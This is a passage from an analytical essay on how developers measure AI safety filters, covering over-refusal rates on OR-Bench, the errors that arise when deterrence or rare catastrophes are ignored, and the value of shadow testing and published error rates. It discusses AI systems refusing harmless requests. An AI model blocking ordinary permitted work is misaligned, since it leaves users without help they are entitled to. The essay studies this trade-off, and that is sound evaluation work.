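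For general-purpose models, the hard OR-Bench prompts suggest a large improvement. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of them in 2024, while Opus 5 with its filter refused 23.6% in 2026. Refusals would probably have fallen somewhat even without better methods, because researchers chose the prompts partly because the 2024 models refused them. Developers may also have trained later models on these prompts. The filter comparisons are better evidence that the trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests improved, because they measured attacks and refusals on the same systems.

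### When safety looks worth too little

Other errors make protection look less valuable than it is. Suppose the broad filter deters 80 of the 100 people who would have sent harmful requests and stops 19 of the remaining 20. The developer would record only 19 prevented harms, with about 1,053 harmless requests blocked for each. If the 80 people it deterred gave up, the filter prevented 99 harms and blocked about 202 harmless requests for each. But if they used another company's model instead, the filter protected the developer more than the public.

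Rare catastrophes cause a larger error. If one request in a million would lead to a catastrophe, a test of 100,000 requests will contain none about 90% of the time. In those tests, the filter will seem to prevent no catastrophes, and any harmless request it blocked will look like pure waste.

Longer tests reduce uncertainty about the rate of catastrophe only slowly. After a million requests without a catastrophe, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in a million. If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as losing one answer, a developer should block requests when the risk exceeds one in a million. Someone who relies only on recorded harm could therefore remove the filter shortly before a request that would cause a catastrophe.

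For such harms, a developer has to combine usage data with a threat model and tests of what the AI can do. Because estimates made this way are uncertain, the developer should also state in advance which results would justify loosening the filter.

### Better ways to measure the cost

To compare filters fairly, a developer can adjust each one until it stops the same share of harmful requests and then count the harmless requests it blocks. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that, at equal robustness, larger filters generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. However, that robustness was only 20%, and the results could differ at the level of protection a developer would need.

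For low-stakes uses, randomly loosening a restriction would help solve the selective labels problem. If the developer in the first example let through 1,000 randomly chosen requests that the broad filter had blocked, about five would be harmful, and the developer would learn that the filter had wrongly blocked the other 995 or so. Letting five harmful requests through to learn this may be acceptable if the harm is spam, but not if it is help with a dangerous virus.

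An employer could give an approved AI tool to some randomly chosen departments several months before the others. It could then compare leaks and completed work between the two groups, and ask staff anonymously about their use of personal accounts. Choosing departments at random would keep the systematic differences between strict and lenient organizations out of the comparison. Each department would need similar monitoring, or the employer might mistake better detection for more leaks.

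A developer can also run a filter silently before letting it block anything. Anthropic ran its final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, recording which requests the filter would have refused. Such a test shows how many users a filter would affect, without inconveniencing any of them. Reviewers still have to check which flags are mistakes, and attackers have no reason to adapt to a filter that never stops them. If the threat is severe, the developer also needs to keep another safeguard active during the test.

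Finally, developers should publish both error rates and state which requests they counted. When Anthropic announced June's stricter coding filter and August's narrower biology filter, it gave a figure for each improvement but none for what might have become worse.

A developer worried that detailed results would help attackers could publish only overall rates, keep the test questions secret, and let outside testers check the results. Such access is possible, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested both the old and new versions of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. If those testers ran both versions on the same harmful and harmless requests, they could report how many harmful requests each missed and how much legitimate work each blocked.
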